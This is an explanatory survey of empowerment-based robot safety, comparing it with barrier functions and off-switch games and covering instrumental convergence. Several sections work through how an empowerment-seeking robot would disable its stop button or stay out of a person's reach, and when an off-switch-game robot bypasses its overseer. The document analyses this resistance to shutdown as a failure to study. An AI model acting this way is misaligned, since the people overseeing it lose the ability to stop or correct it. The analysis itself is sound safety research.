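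Suppose the wheeled robot's floor ends at a long drop. A fallen robot cannot move, and its sensors give the same reading wherever it lands. Looking two steps ahead on open floor, the robot has 13 possible outcomes, or 3.70 bits. At the edge, it can reach nine cells or fall, which makes ten outcomes, or 3.32 bits. After a fall, it has only one possible outcome, or zero bits. A robot that moves towards higher values will therefore back away from the edge.

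However, the warning comes late. With one cell of floor between the robot and the drop, the value is still 3.70 bits, because the fall replaces the one missing cell as an outcome. With a three-step horizon, the warning comes one cell earlier, as the number of outcomes decreases from 25 to 22. At the edge, the measure counts the fall as one of the robot's ten options.

### Balancing without a task reward

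Jung and colleagues tested an empowerment-seeking controller on simulated machines that fall over when left alone. The controller chose actions by the one-step method and received no reward for balancing.

The controller swung a pendulum with a weak motor upright and held it there, as in the later test by Tiomkin and colleagues. The researchers also calculated the best behaviour for the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright quickly, and found that it was nearly the same as the controller's behaviour.

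The second machine was a bicycle moving at constant speed, with a rider who could lean or turn the handlebar. Once the bicycle leaned more than 12 degrees, the simulation treated it as fallen, and no action had any effect after that. The researchers combined 11 starting angles with 13 starting rates of roll, and counted a run as a success if the bicycle was still going after 20 seconds. It stayed up from a wide range of starts. Many of the failures began in positions from which no controller could have saved it. Sampling error in the empowerment estimate caused one failure, in which the bicycle started vertical but rolling sideways. That failure disappeared with more samples.

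The third was an acrobot, a two-part machine resembling a gymnast on a high bar who can apply force only at the hips. It swung up and balanced in a handstand. For this test, the researchers supplied part of the solution by adding an action from a conventional controller designed to hold the handstand. The empowerment drive still had to bring the machine close enough to a handstand for that action to work.

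In all three machines, falling over and losing control go together, so avoiding one avoids the other. Jung and colleagues accordingly consider empowerment particularly suited to problems where the aim is to keep a system "alive" by staying in a stable region. They also report that they informally looked for the shortest horizon that would achieve the desired effect in each experiment. An engineer who does this must already know what safe behaviour looks like, which weakens the claim that maximising empowerment produces it without human guidance.

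### Finding a way past obstacles

In *CORBYS Cognitive Control Architecture for Robotic Follower* (2013), Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues applied the idea to a physical robot that follows a human co-worker. They first calculated the robot's empowerment at regularly spaced points in a test room. While the robot was running, the program scaled these values up for points nearer the person and planned a path through the points with the highest results. In their example, the robot drives around obstacles to a spot that is no closer to the person than the spot directly behind them, but that gives the robot more ways to continue.

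The paper credits empowerment with keeping the robot clear of obstacles, but it does not report the number of collisions or compare the robot with one that plans without empowerment. The robot also had a separate emergency stop that cut power to the wheels when its laser scanner detected something too close in front. A low collision count would therefore have been weak evidence for empowerment unless the researchers had also tested the robot with only the emergency stop.

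Zhao and colleagues used a simulation to test the trade-off between speed and control. A ball had to cross a box divided by a thick wall with two tunnels through it. The middle tunnel was narrow and close to the goal, and the one on the right was wider but further away. Both were ten units long, and the ball could move at most half a unit per step in each direction. A ball in the middle of a tunnel could not get out within the five-step horizon, so it had few distinguishable futures. It had even fewer in the narrow tunnel, because it hit the walls more often.

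The ball's reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus its empowerment multiplied by a weight, β. As β increased, the trained ball tended to take the wider tunnel and took longer to reach the goal. The researchers showed the ball's trajectories but did not count accidents. The ball could not have a serious accident, because the simulation put it back at the nearest surface whenever it ran into a wall. The experiment shows that an empowerment reward can change an agent's route, but finding out whether the new route is safer would require a test in which collisions have consequences.

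*C-STEP* comes closer to such a test. A simulated drone had to fly past an obstacle whose width and position varied, and a collision ended the attempt. During training, the program multiplied the reward for being near the target by log(*cV*), where *V* is the volume the drone could reach within one second without colliding, and *c* is a constant. The logarithm is negative when *V* is below 1/*c*, so a smaller *c* makes the drone more cautious. (The paper gives this threshold as *c*, but 1/*c* follows from the formula.) *V* depends on speed as well as position, since a drone flying fast towards a wall has fewer ways to avoid it.

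| Training | Success on 100 maps | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Without empowerment | 82% | 6.56 s |
| *c* = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| *c* = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| *c* = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The most cautious drone also spent about 86% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. Luck in the choice of maps is unlikely to explain a drop from 18 failures to one, but it could explain a drop from 18 to 11. The paper reports success rates rather than collision counts, and it acknowledges that it includes no significance tests, no comparison with other safety methods and no flights with a real drone. The measure also leaves out every path that ends in a collision. This avoids counting the fall as an option, but someone must still define a collision for the simulator, so the method does need one danger to be specified in advance.

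### A proposed safety filter

A *runtime safety filter* checks each action a robot is about to take and changes or blocks the risky ones. In *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Anže Rifel (2025) proposes building one from empowerment and related measures. It would penalise moves into states where the robot has little control and is therefore unlikely to recover. Rifel plans to test this first on a pendulum, then on a robot arm that picks up and places objects in a workspace with no-go zones. He would measure collisions, successful retreats from low-control states, completed tasks and the amount of training needed.

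The proposal states only expected results. Rifel expects the penalty to reduce safety violations significantly, and a heavier penalty to make learning safer but slower. The experiments as described would also test a weaker safeguard than a filter, because a penalty in the training reward discourages risky actions but doesn't prevent the trained robot from taking them. The plan also includes explicit penalties near boundaries, so the experiments would have to separate the effect of those penalties from that of empowerment.

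### Safety methods from control theory

Control theorists usually begin by defining which states are unsafe. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. *Reachability analysis* often works backwards from the failures to find every state from which the system can no longer avoid them. Both differ from empowerment in how they classify a robot standing still at the edge of the drop. The robot can stay there forever or drive away, so it is inside the viability kernel, although its empowerment is reduced.

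A robot in danger can also score higher than a safe one. A robot on ice slides one cell towards the drop at every step, and it can steer left or right but cannot stop. If the drop begins three cells ahead, the robot is certain to fall. Over a two-step horizon, however, it can still reach five positions, which gives it 2.32 bits. A robot parked in the dead end of a corridor is in no danger but has only 1.58 bits over the same horizon. A three-step horizon would correct the comparison, because every path on the ice would then end in the same fall and the sliding robot would have zero bits.

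*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) calculates both quantities in one small simulated world. As noise increases and repairs require more resources, the viability kernel shrinks and empowerment collapses along the same boundary. This fits the early-warning claim, but the agreement partly results from how the paper measures empowerment. It takes the median over states inside the kernel, so no states are left to measure when the kernel disappears.

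A *control barrier function* turns a stated safe set into a rule for each action. It assigns every state *x* a number *h*(*x*) that is zero or more when the state is safe. In a system that moves in steps, the rule can be

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(present state), with γ between 0 and 1

If *h* is the distance to a wall and γ is 0.2, a robot one metre away may move at most 20 centimetres closer in the next step, then 16, and so on. If its program outputs a move of 50 centimetres, the filter cuts it to 20. As long as the robot can always stay within the limit, it never reaches the wall. The safe set is then *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts in it stays in it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) applies such a filter to robots that act on camera images and written instructions, with *h* based on the distance between a simplified outline of the robot and the obstacle it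 perceives.

The guarantee fails if the robot cannot obey the rule. Suppose it is one metre from the wall and moving at 30 centimetres per step, and each step of braking reduces that by only 2 centimetres. It needs 2.1 metres to stop, but a barrier function based on distance alone counts the state as safe because the distance is still positive. *SAFTER* (2026) criticises conventional barrier functions for this and adds a check that a prepared backup manoeuvre would still work. That check can require evaluating 2,400 future conditions for a single decision. The collision-free volume in *C-STEP* would also reflect the danger if the horizon covered the time needed to stop.

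Errors in perception and in the robot's model of the world also weaken the guarantee. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a controller learned from images how to avoid a specified set of failures. It succeeded from 240 of 250 starting states in which an exact controller could have guaranteed safety. When its model had never learned that the robot could turn right, the controller classified states as unsafe if only a right turn would prevent a collision. The same gap would lower an estimate of empowerment, because the count of options would leave out the right turn.

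Researchers testing safety filters count collisions. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a barrier filter reduced steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but also lowered task success from 67.3% to 59.3%. With additional training methods, task success rose to 71.0% and steps with a collision fell to 0.5 per thousand. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%, without a significant change in task success.

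These numbers are not comparable with the drone results because the robots and tasks differ. *C-STEP* leaves a direct comparison with barrier functions to future work and suggests using the two together. That seems sensible, because a barrier function can enforce the limits that engineers know how to state, while a reward for empowerment may keep the robot out of situations that limit its options and that nobody thought to list. Of the two, only the barrier function comes with a proof, which covers only the limits written into it.

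### What a count of futures leaves out

An agent that can reliably reach eight distinguishable futures has 3 bits of empowerment, whether one or seven of those futures are harmful. A robot locked in place on a freight lift carrying it to a safe floor has zero bits, as does a robot lying in pieces at the bottom of the shaft.

The argument that having more options makes an agent safer assumes that at least one option is good and that the agent will recognise and choose it, but empowerment ensures neither. An agent with bad judgement has more ways to cause damage with 3 bits of control than with 1. Some options are also dangerous in themselves. A robot next to a valve that would flood the building can bring about more distinguishable outcomes than it could elsewhere, so a drive for empowerment draws the robot towards the valve.

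Whether high empowerment means safety therefore depends on how harmful outcomes are spread among the possible ones. The argument works well in the bicycle simulation, where a single kind of failure removes every option, but badly where harmful outcomes are as numerous and varied as good ones.

The horizon is also hard to set. If a robot looks ahead for less time than it needs to stop, its empowerment may drop only once a collision is unavoidable. *C-STEP* recommends a horizon equal to the time needed to stop from full speed in the worst case. If the horizon is much longer, all the sampled paths may end in a collision, and the estimate then drops to zero even when a careful driver would have avoided one. Stopping time is a reasonable guide for a drone but does not help with dangers that develop slowly. For example, a robot in a room that a guard will lock in an hour has full empowerment until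 the locking comes within its horizon.

An empowerment-driven agent also avoids noise, whether or not the noise is dangerous. Suppose the robot looks one step ahead and can choose between a smooth ledge and a wide patch of gravel. On the ledge, every action has a predictable result, and one of them sends the robot over the edge. Its five actions lead to five distinct outcomes, so the ledge scores 2.32 bits, the highest possible score for five actions. On the gravel, its wheels sometimes slip, which lowers the score although nothing bad can happen there, so the robot would prefer the ledge. People and other machines can also be unpredictable, so a robot may avoid them too.

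Predictable surroundings can also hold an agent back. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck playing with a controllable object that has many states, much as people get hooked on computer games. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) treat empowerment as a drive for competence that intelligent agents must balance against curiosity. An agent that never leaves the area where its actions work is safe in a sense, but it is of little use and learns nothing about dangers elsewhere.

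### Keeping options open while pursuing a goal

Part of the answer may be to count only options that serve a purpose. Catenacci Volpi and Polani define *goal-directed empowerment* as

*Ē*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*), subject to E[*Q*(*s*, *A*)] ≥ *Q̄*

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward an agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence *a* and then acts as well as it can. *Q̄* is the lowest average value of *Q* the designer will accept. The formula is the usual one for empowerment, except that it excludes ways of choosing actions whose average *Q* is below *Q̄*. In practice, the designer sets a weight μ on the task. When μ is zero the agent pursues only empowerment, and when μ is very large it takes the best route to its goal.

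An agent that commits to a goal has fewer options. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid where one move in five slipped sideways, the agent's options averaged 1.93 bits over all states when μ was zero. This average fell towards zero as the agent came to accept only the best routes.

In another grid, the shortest route led through a tunnel and the alternatives were much longer. At μ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, at 0.04 it stopped one cell in, and at 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. The researchers interpret the stopping as caution, since an agent outside the tunnel is better placed if its task changes, but an agent that stops has failed its task if the task stays the same.

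The researchers also tested whether this caution helps. One agent took the shortest route through a tunnel, and another took a longer route with more options. After five to eight steps, the researchers moved the goal to a random place, and each agent headed there. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the agent with more options did no worse than the other, and perhaps slightly better. The score covered only the time after the goal moved, so it did not include the disadvantage of taking the longer route when the goal stays put. The result is therefore only weak evidence that keeping options open is generally beneficial.

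Weighting the task also changed how the agent dealt with noise. With two goals available, it had to cross either slippery cells or a cell with a small penalty. At μ = 6.7 it took the penalty to avoid the slippery cells. At μ = 10.2 it crossed the slippery cells, as an agent pursuing only the reward would. In both cases it delayed choosing between the goals for as long as it could.

Goal-directed empowerment improves on a bare count of futures, but it only requires their average value to meet a minimum. Suppose seven of eight futures have a value of 0, one is a disaster with a value of −8, and the designer accepts an average of −1. Choosing all eight with equal odds gives exactly that average, so the agent can keep the disaster among its options and score 3 bits. Without the disaster, it would score only log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. To rule out the disaster, the designer has to set a stricter minimum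 or forbid that outcome directly. Either way, the reward has to be low for that outcome, so somebody must have thought of it beforehand.

### Whose safety?

Everything so far concerns dangers to the agent itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that rewards focused on the agent can help it avoid getting trapped or damaged, but do not discourage it from damaging its environment in ways that its reward leaves out. The paper acknowledges that maximising empowerment would encourage an agent to avoid irreversible side effects, because these can close off its own options, but says it would also encourage interference. For example, a robot might hold a lift at the ground floor to keep its access to the rest of the building, while people upstairs wait. According to the paper, it is unclear how to define a measure based on empowerment that would avoid this.

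Salge and Polani want a robot to preserve itself, protect people and respond to their actions. They identify an agent's concern for its own empowerment with only the first of these aims. They also treat safety as secondary to the robot's main task, and do not claim that empowerment gives a complete account of ethical behaviour.

The robot follower also needed a separate rule for people. Leu and colleagues treated everything in the room except the person as an obstacle, and the scaling drew the robot towards the person. To keep the robot from getting too close, they set the value of every point within one metre of the person to zero by hand.

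## What happens when people can stop or redirect the agent

An invented example shows how a stop button affects an agent's empowerment. A robot can bring about four distinguishable outcomes, which gives it 2 bits when nobody can interfere. A person then stands by with a stop button and presses it one time in four, regardless of what the robot is doing. After a press, the robot's sensors register only that it has stopped, so they hold no trace of the action it chose. Its empowerment with the button in place is

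0.75 × 2 = 1.5 bits

Disabling the button brings the value back to 2 bits. A robot that acts only to keep its empowerment high will therefore disable the button if it can.

Warning the robot before each press would leave its average capacity at 1.5 bits, because it would have 2 bits three times in four and none one time in four. The button reduces the capacity more if being stopped looks the same as one of the robot's own outcomes. For example, if one of the four outcomes is standing still and the sensors cannot tell it from being stopped, the capacity is only about 1.27 bits.

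*Transfer empowerment* measures the person's control over the robot, as how much one party's actions can affect what another party's sensors register. While the off button works, pressing it and leaving it alone put the robot in different states, so the person has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over the robot's on/off state, however rarely she presses. Once the robot has disabled the button, it keeps running whatever she does, and her transfer empowerment over that state is zero bits.

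The robot gains half a bit here, and the person loses one bit. But the robot's gain grows with its abilities, because it is always a quarter of what the robot could do undisturbed. A robot with 4,096 possible outcomes, or 12 bits, would gain 3 bits by disabling the button. The person would still lose only 1 bit, since a switch with two positions can carry at most 1 bit.

These results assume that her presses don't depend on the robot's choice. Suppose she presses only when the robot is about to cause one particular outcome, such as breaking a window. The robot can still produce four readings, one for each of the three other outcomes and one for being stopped. It has 2 bits with or without the button, so it gains nothing by disabling the button. Over a longer horizon, being stopped would also prevent later outcomes, so the robot would again gain from disabling the button.

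### Three kinds of empowerment

Salge and Polani consider a person and a robot that share a world. They measure empowerment in three ways and propose these measures as replacements for the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

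| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First: protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second: obey people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third: preserve itself |

In each case, the robot chooses its own actions to keep the quantity high. Salge and Polani want to capture the intuitions that make the laws seem reasonable, and do not expect this to reproduce the laws exactly. They test the idea in small simulations, which they describe as proofs of principle.

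#### The robot's own empowerment

The first simulation simplifies the set-up with the robot that follows a co-worker. A safety mechanism shuts the robot down whenever it is within a fixed distance of the person. The robot cannot act inside that zone, so its empowerment there is zero. Its empowerment is also low just outside the zone, because the person may walk towards the robot during the next three steps. A robot that acts only on its own empowerment therefore keeps away from people.

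The robot predicted the person's movements better when its model included their direction of travel, towards the upper left. The low empowerment values then shifted in that direction and the boundary became sharper, so the robot could stay fairly close on the opposite side without losing much empowerment. Salge and Polani also point out that a person who might repair the robot would attract it, if the benefit came within the horizon. Without such a benefit, they expect the robot to drift away over time.

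The robot may have trouble acquiring a better model of people. While it is still learning, it cannot tell a person who is unpredictable from one it does not yet understand, and both lower its empowerment. It may therefore avoid the people it most needs to learn about. Salge and Polani suggest that such a robot would have to be socialized in an organised way, as young animals and children are.

Keeping its distance makes the robot less likely to run into anyone, but it also keeps the robot out of reach of the person who could stop it. The safety mechanism thus gives the robot a reason to reduce people's control over it. The simulated robot could only do this by moving away, but a robot that could switch off its own proximity sensor would have an easier way.

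#### Human empowerment

The second simulation contains a laser beam that blocks the person's path. The robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. It is lowest when the robot is right next to her, in her way. A robot that acts to raise her empowerment would therefore step into the beam, even though nobody has told it what lasers are or where she wants to go. It would do so only when she is near the beam, because otherwise the beam does not limit what she can do within the horizon.

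To calculate this, the robot has to recognise the person and know roughly what she can do and perceive. The horizon also limits which kinds of help the calculation favours. Salge and Polani compare the problem to environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. Over a short horizon, such a law counts only as a loss. They consider the measure best suited to preventing immediate obstruction and harm.

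#### Transfer empowerment

Neither quantity gives the robot a reason to stay near the person, so Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment to provide one. In the simulation with the safety mechanism, it is highest in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance. There, she can stop the robot by stepping towards it or leave it running by stepping away. A robot that acts to keep this value high would stay where she can stop it.

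A robot and a person can be within reach of each other without being physically close. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see her. The value was then high wherever the robot had a clear view of her, and highest at a distance, where there was no risk of a shutdown. Salge and Polani call this kind of reach *operational proximity*.

The ring lies exactly where the robot's own empowerment begins to drop. They explain that control of a shared variable is "a limited resource", so if one agent has full control of it, the other has none. For the same reason, they measure transfer empowerment from the person to the robot, because measuring it in the opposite direction could reward the robot for taking control away from her.

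The remark holds when two parties act independently and neither knows what the other will do. The information their actions carry into a variable then cannot total more than the variable's entropy. But people often share control by taking turns. If a corridor light has a switch at each end, the robot and the person each have 1 bit of control over it as long as the other leaves their switch alone. They compete for control only if both try to set the light at the same time.

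Transfer empowerment also doesn't depend on what the person wants her actions to achieve. Salge and Polani state that only the consistency of the robot's response counts, so a robot that speeds up at every signal to stop and stops at every signal to go scores the same 1 bit as an obedient one. They suggest that people could learn how a robot responds to their movements and use the right ones as gestures. That might work for an owner with time to practise, but not for a bystander who needs the robot to stop the first time.

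The calculation is also open-loop, so it does not properly cover a robot that reacts to the person within the horizon. Salge and Polani acknowledge this gap, because such reactions can greatly increase transfer empowerment.

### A companion in a video game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used a similar combination to control a non-player character (NPC), a computer-controlled character that accompanies the player in a video game. They wanted the companion to protect the player, help without getting in the way, and stay alive. Programmers usually script such behaviour, and the scripts fail in situations the programmers did not foresee.

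The game takes place in rooms and corridors on a grid. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns, and each can move one step, shoot or do nothing. The companion looks two of its own actions ahead and picks the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment

Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion can affect what the player perceives, so it rewards the companion for being in a position to help. Salge and Polani later advised against using it in this direction, from companion to player.

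In the first scene, an enemy was about to shoot the player. The companion killed the enemy as long as it gave the player's empowerment any weight, even if the enemy was no threat to the companion. At first, this worked only if the companion looked far enough ahead to foresee the player's death, because wounded characters could do as much as healthy ones. The researchers therefore made characters' actions more likely to fail as their health declined, so that each wound lowered their empowerment.

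In the second scene, the player walked through a narrow corridor. The companion would have stayed in the middle of the room if guided only by its own empowerment. With a weight of at least 0.3 on transfer empowerment, it followed the player. A third scene tested whether the companion would get in the way. It stayed close to the player but mostly off the player's path.

In the third scene, the companion also tended to flee from the player's line of fire, because its model treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" assumption. When the companion predicts what the player will do, it leaves out any action that would probably reduce its own empowerment to zero. They consider some assumption of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

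In the last scene, enemies threatened both characters. The companion saved itself and then killed the player's attacker if the player would survive the first shot, but sacrificed itself if that shot would have killed the player.

The researchers evaluated the companion by watching these short scenes and postponed testing how people enjoy playing with it. The abstract of Guckelsberger's thesis (Game AI Research Group, 2020) describes his studies of companions and adversaries as qualitative and observational. These studies show that the formula can produce helpful behaviour, but not how reliably it does so in other games.

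The trust assumption could also be applied to a stop button, since a press reduces the robot's empowerment to zero. A robot that leaves presses out of its predictions would calculate its empowerment as 2 bits in the opening example, whether or not the button works. It would have no reason to disable the button or avoid the person, and she could still stop it. However, the assumption is false, and a robot that learns from experience would discover this unless its designers prevented it. The robot would also have no reason to protect the button, so it would cut the button's cable if the shortest route to some goal involved doing so.

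### How to weight the three quantities

The obvious way to follow Asimov would be a strict order in which the robot considers its own empowerment only when its options are equally good for human empowerment. Salge and Polani expect that such a robot would never consider its own empowerment, because almost every choice affects human empowerment at least slightly. They also doubt that a strict order is desirable, since the player in the game may be better off taking a minor wound than losing the companion. Under Asimov's own order, a robot would have to let every robot on Earth be destroyed rather than give one person a scratch.

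A weighted sum allows such trade-offs, but somebody has to choose the weights. Guckelsberger and colleagues found theirs by experimenting and warn that the same values might not work in another game. Changing the sign of a weight can turn a companion into an adversary. In *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), the adversaries are characters that choose actions to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's.

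Weights that keep a robot from disabling its stop button may also fail as the robot becomes more capable. In the opening example, a robot that gives equal weight to its own empowerment and to the person's transfer empowerment leaves the button alone, because disabling it would add 0.5 bits of the robot's own empowerment and remove 1 bit of transfer empowerment. With the same weights, the 12-bit robot disables the button, because it gains 3 bits of its own empowerment and still loses only 1 bit of transfer empowerment. To prevent this, transfer empowerment would need more than three times the weight of the robot's own empowerment.

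Salge and Polani suggest a way to avoid arbitrary weights. They argue that people build robots mainly to increase their own options. A robot that responds to people extends what they can do, and a robot that stays in working order can help them later. They therefore conjecture that a robot maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would respond to people and preserve itself without a separate reason to do either. In the scratch case, such a robot would consider all the people the other robots could protect in the future.

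They have not tested this conjecture, and it requires predictions far beyond the few steps in their simulations. The approach may also fail to protect the stop button. The person's options include stopping the robot, but also everything the robot could do for her later. If the robot's model assigns several bits to its future help and one bit to the button, the robot has a reason to keep running against her wishes. The result also depends on what she can perceive in the model. If her modelled sensors do not register whether the robot is running, disabling the button may not lower her calculated empowerment.

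### When uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer

Empowerment does not reflect why someone presses a button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a person, although it does not know exactly what she wants. The robot is considering an action, and it has three choices:

- It can carry out the action at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch.
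- It can propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero to her.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) classifies this as a game of incomplete information, because the person knows what the action is worth to her and the robot does not.

For example, suppose the robot believes there is a 75% chance that the action is worth 4 to her and a 25% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she gets the 4 when the action is good and avoids the loss when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average, more than either alternative.

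Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. Unlike the robot with the trust assumption, this robot has a reason to keep its switch working, because her decision gives it information.

#### When the reason fails

If she presses the switch at random, her decision contains no information. If she does so one time in four, as in the opening example, waiting is worth only 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, while acting at once is worth 1, so the robot bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike, which a robot would also do well to guard against.

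Mistakes have a similar effect when they are frequent enough. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 3 − 5*e*, which is more than 1 only if *e* is below 40%. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes it tolerates. If it were 99% sure, it would bypass anyone who made the wrong decision more than about 2% of the time. If it were completely certain, it would bypass anyone who had any chance of making a mistake.

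For a robot whose belief about the action's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets an action of value *U* go ahead, and π′ is the slope of π. P(*C*) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on what the action is worth to her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot acts at once if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

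Bypassing a person is sometimes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not understand traffic. But the formula contains only the robot's beliefs, so an overconfident robot that misjudges an adult's competence would bypass her too.

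The robot may also have other ways to find out what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation of their model, in which her decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. In the example, a free test that revealed the action's true value would be worth 3 to the robot, as much as waiting for a person who never makes mistakes and more than waiting for anyone else.

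Designers could try to make the robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how this would affect the robot's usefulness in a version of the game where it receives a noisy signal of the person's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, because it made too little use of its information about her preferences. Its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from.

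The original game has one round, and the robot's beliefs are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences, and the robot uses this to estimate what she wants. The main result is similar. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational. If she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it. The paper leaves repeated rounds for future work.

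### Specifying controllability by people in practice

Engineers describe controllability by people in terms of interfaces and procedures. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, is a technical specification from two international standards bodies. It provides a vocabulary for this purpose:

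- A *controller* is an authorised human or other external agent that controls the system.
- A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can intervene, such as a switch.
- A *transfer of control* is a handover of control points, in which one controller releases them (*disengagement*) and another takes them over (*engagement*).
- A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Uncertain states count as unsafe.
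- The *cost of control* includes the time, energy and materials that an intervention uses, as well as its side effects.

Under these definitions, switching a system off does not necessarily make it safe. A drone switched off in mid-air has responded to its controller but is not in a safe state. The controller can also be another machine, and ISO/IEC deliberately leave open who or what is in charge. A system could therefore be controllable in their sense even if no person could stop it.

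According to ISO/IEC, a transfer of control should ideally take a reasonable amount of time and interrupt the system and the controller as little as possible. Designers should also allow for uncertainty on both sides during the handover and test whether control is effective. Timing also affects transfer empowerment. A stop button that takes ten seconds to work gives a person 1 bit of transfer empowerment over a one-minute horizon but none over a five-second one. The shorter horizon is the relevant one if the robot is five seconds from a wall.

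In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list questions that designers can ask about a system. Some are about whether the operator can intervene while the system is in use. These include whether the operator can halt the system (*interruptibility*), whether the operator can modify it or change its goals (*corrigibility*), and whether it behaves safely after an emergency halt. Another question is whether the system's goals support such interventions, or at least do not conflict with them.

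An operator may be able to change a system from outside by switching it off, adjusting its settings, changing its algorithms, or limiting resources such as computing power. A dial with 16 settings that each produce a different result gives the operator 4 bits of transfer empowerment, compared with 1 bit for an on/off switch. In an emergency, though, the switch may matter far more than a dial that sets the temperature.

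Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that a system people rely on to prevent harm, such as one connected to a power grid or traffic lights, needs a fail-safe mechanism and spare capacity. Otherwise, people may hesitate to switch it off when they should. They also warn that modifying a system just before it goes into use can invalidate all earlier testing. That would include tests of the off switch.

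Pressing a stop button in a test shows that the button works, but not whether the system's goals would lead it to interfere with the button. A robot that would disable the button if it could reach it will pass any test in which the button is out of reach. Testers therefore have to give the system a chance to interfere and see whether it does, as researchers have done in shutdown tests with language models.

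## Why agents may seek control whatever their goals

A robot that has to deliver a parcel has a reason to keep its battery charged and its route clear, because it can't make the delivery if it gets stranded. It seeks control only as a means, and has no use for it once the parcel has arrived. If a robot acts only to keep its empowerment high, control is its goal. The two robots may behave alike for a long time, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to change their behaviour, because a new task may remove the delivery robot's reason to seek control but won't remove the other robot's.

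### Control as a means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable AI system will resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its designers take special care, even if they built it only to play chess. A chess program can't win games while it is off, and more computing power helps it win more of them. Similar reasons would apply to many other goals. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general claim, now known as *instrumental convergence*, that some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

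Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates for subgoals that help with many different final goals. They include staying alive, gathering resources and information, improving one's own thinking, keeping options open, and keeping one's final goal unchanged. As an example of the last, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from making it want fewer, since the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Tarsney points out that many of these subgoals are ways of having power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals.

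Omohundro's informal argument doesn't establish what proportion of goals make control useful, or what the agent's environment must be like for control to be useful. Turner and colleagues set out to answer both questions with a theorem.

### POWER in a small example

The theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concerns a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite number of states in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A goal is a *reward function* *R*, which assigns a number to every state. The agent wants the largest total reward over time, but a reward *t* steps away counts only γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, where γ is between 0 and 1. *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total the agent can expect from state *s* for a given *R*. The definition of POWER is

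POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula leaves out the reward for the present state, *R*(*s*), because the agent is already in that state and can't change it. The factor in front rescales the total into something like an average reward per step. An agent that could get a reward of 1 at every future step, whatever its goal, would have a POWER of 1.

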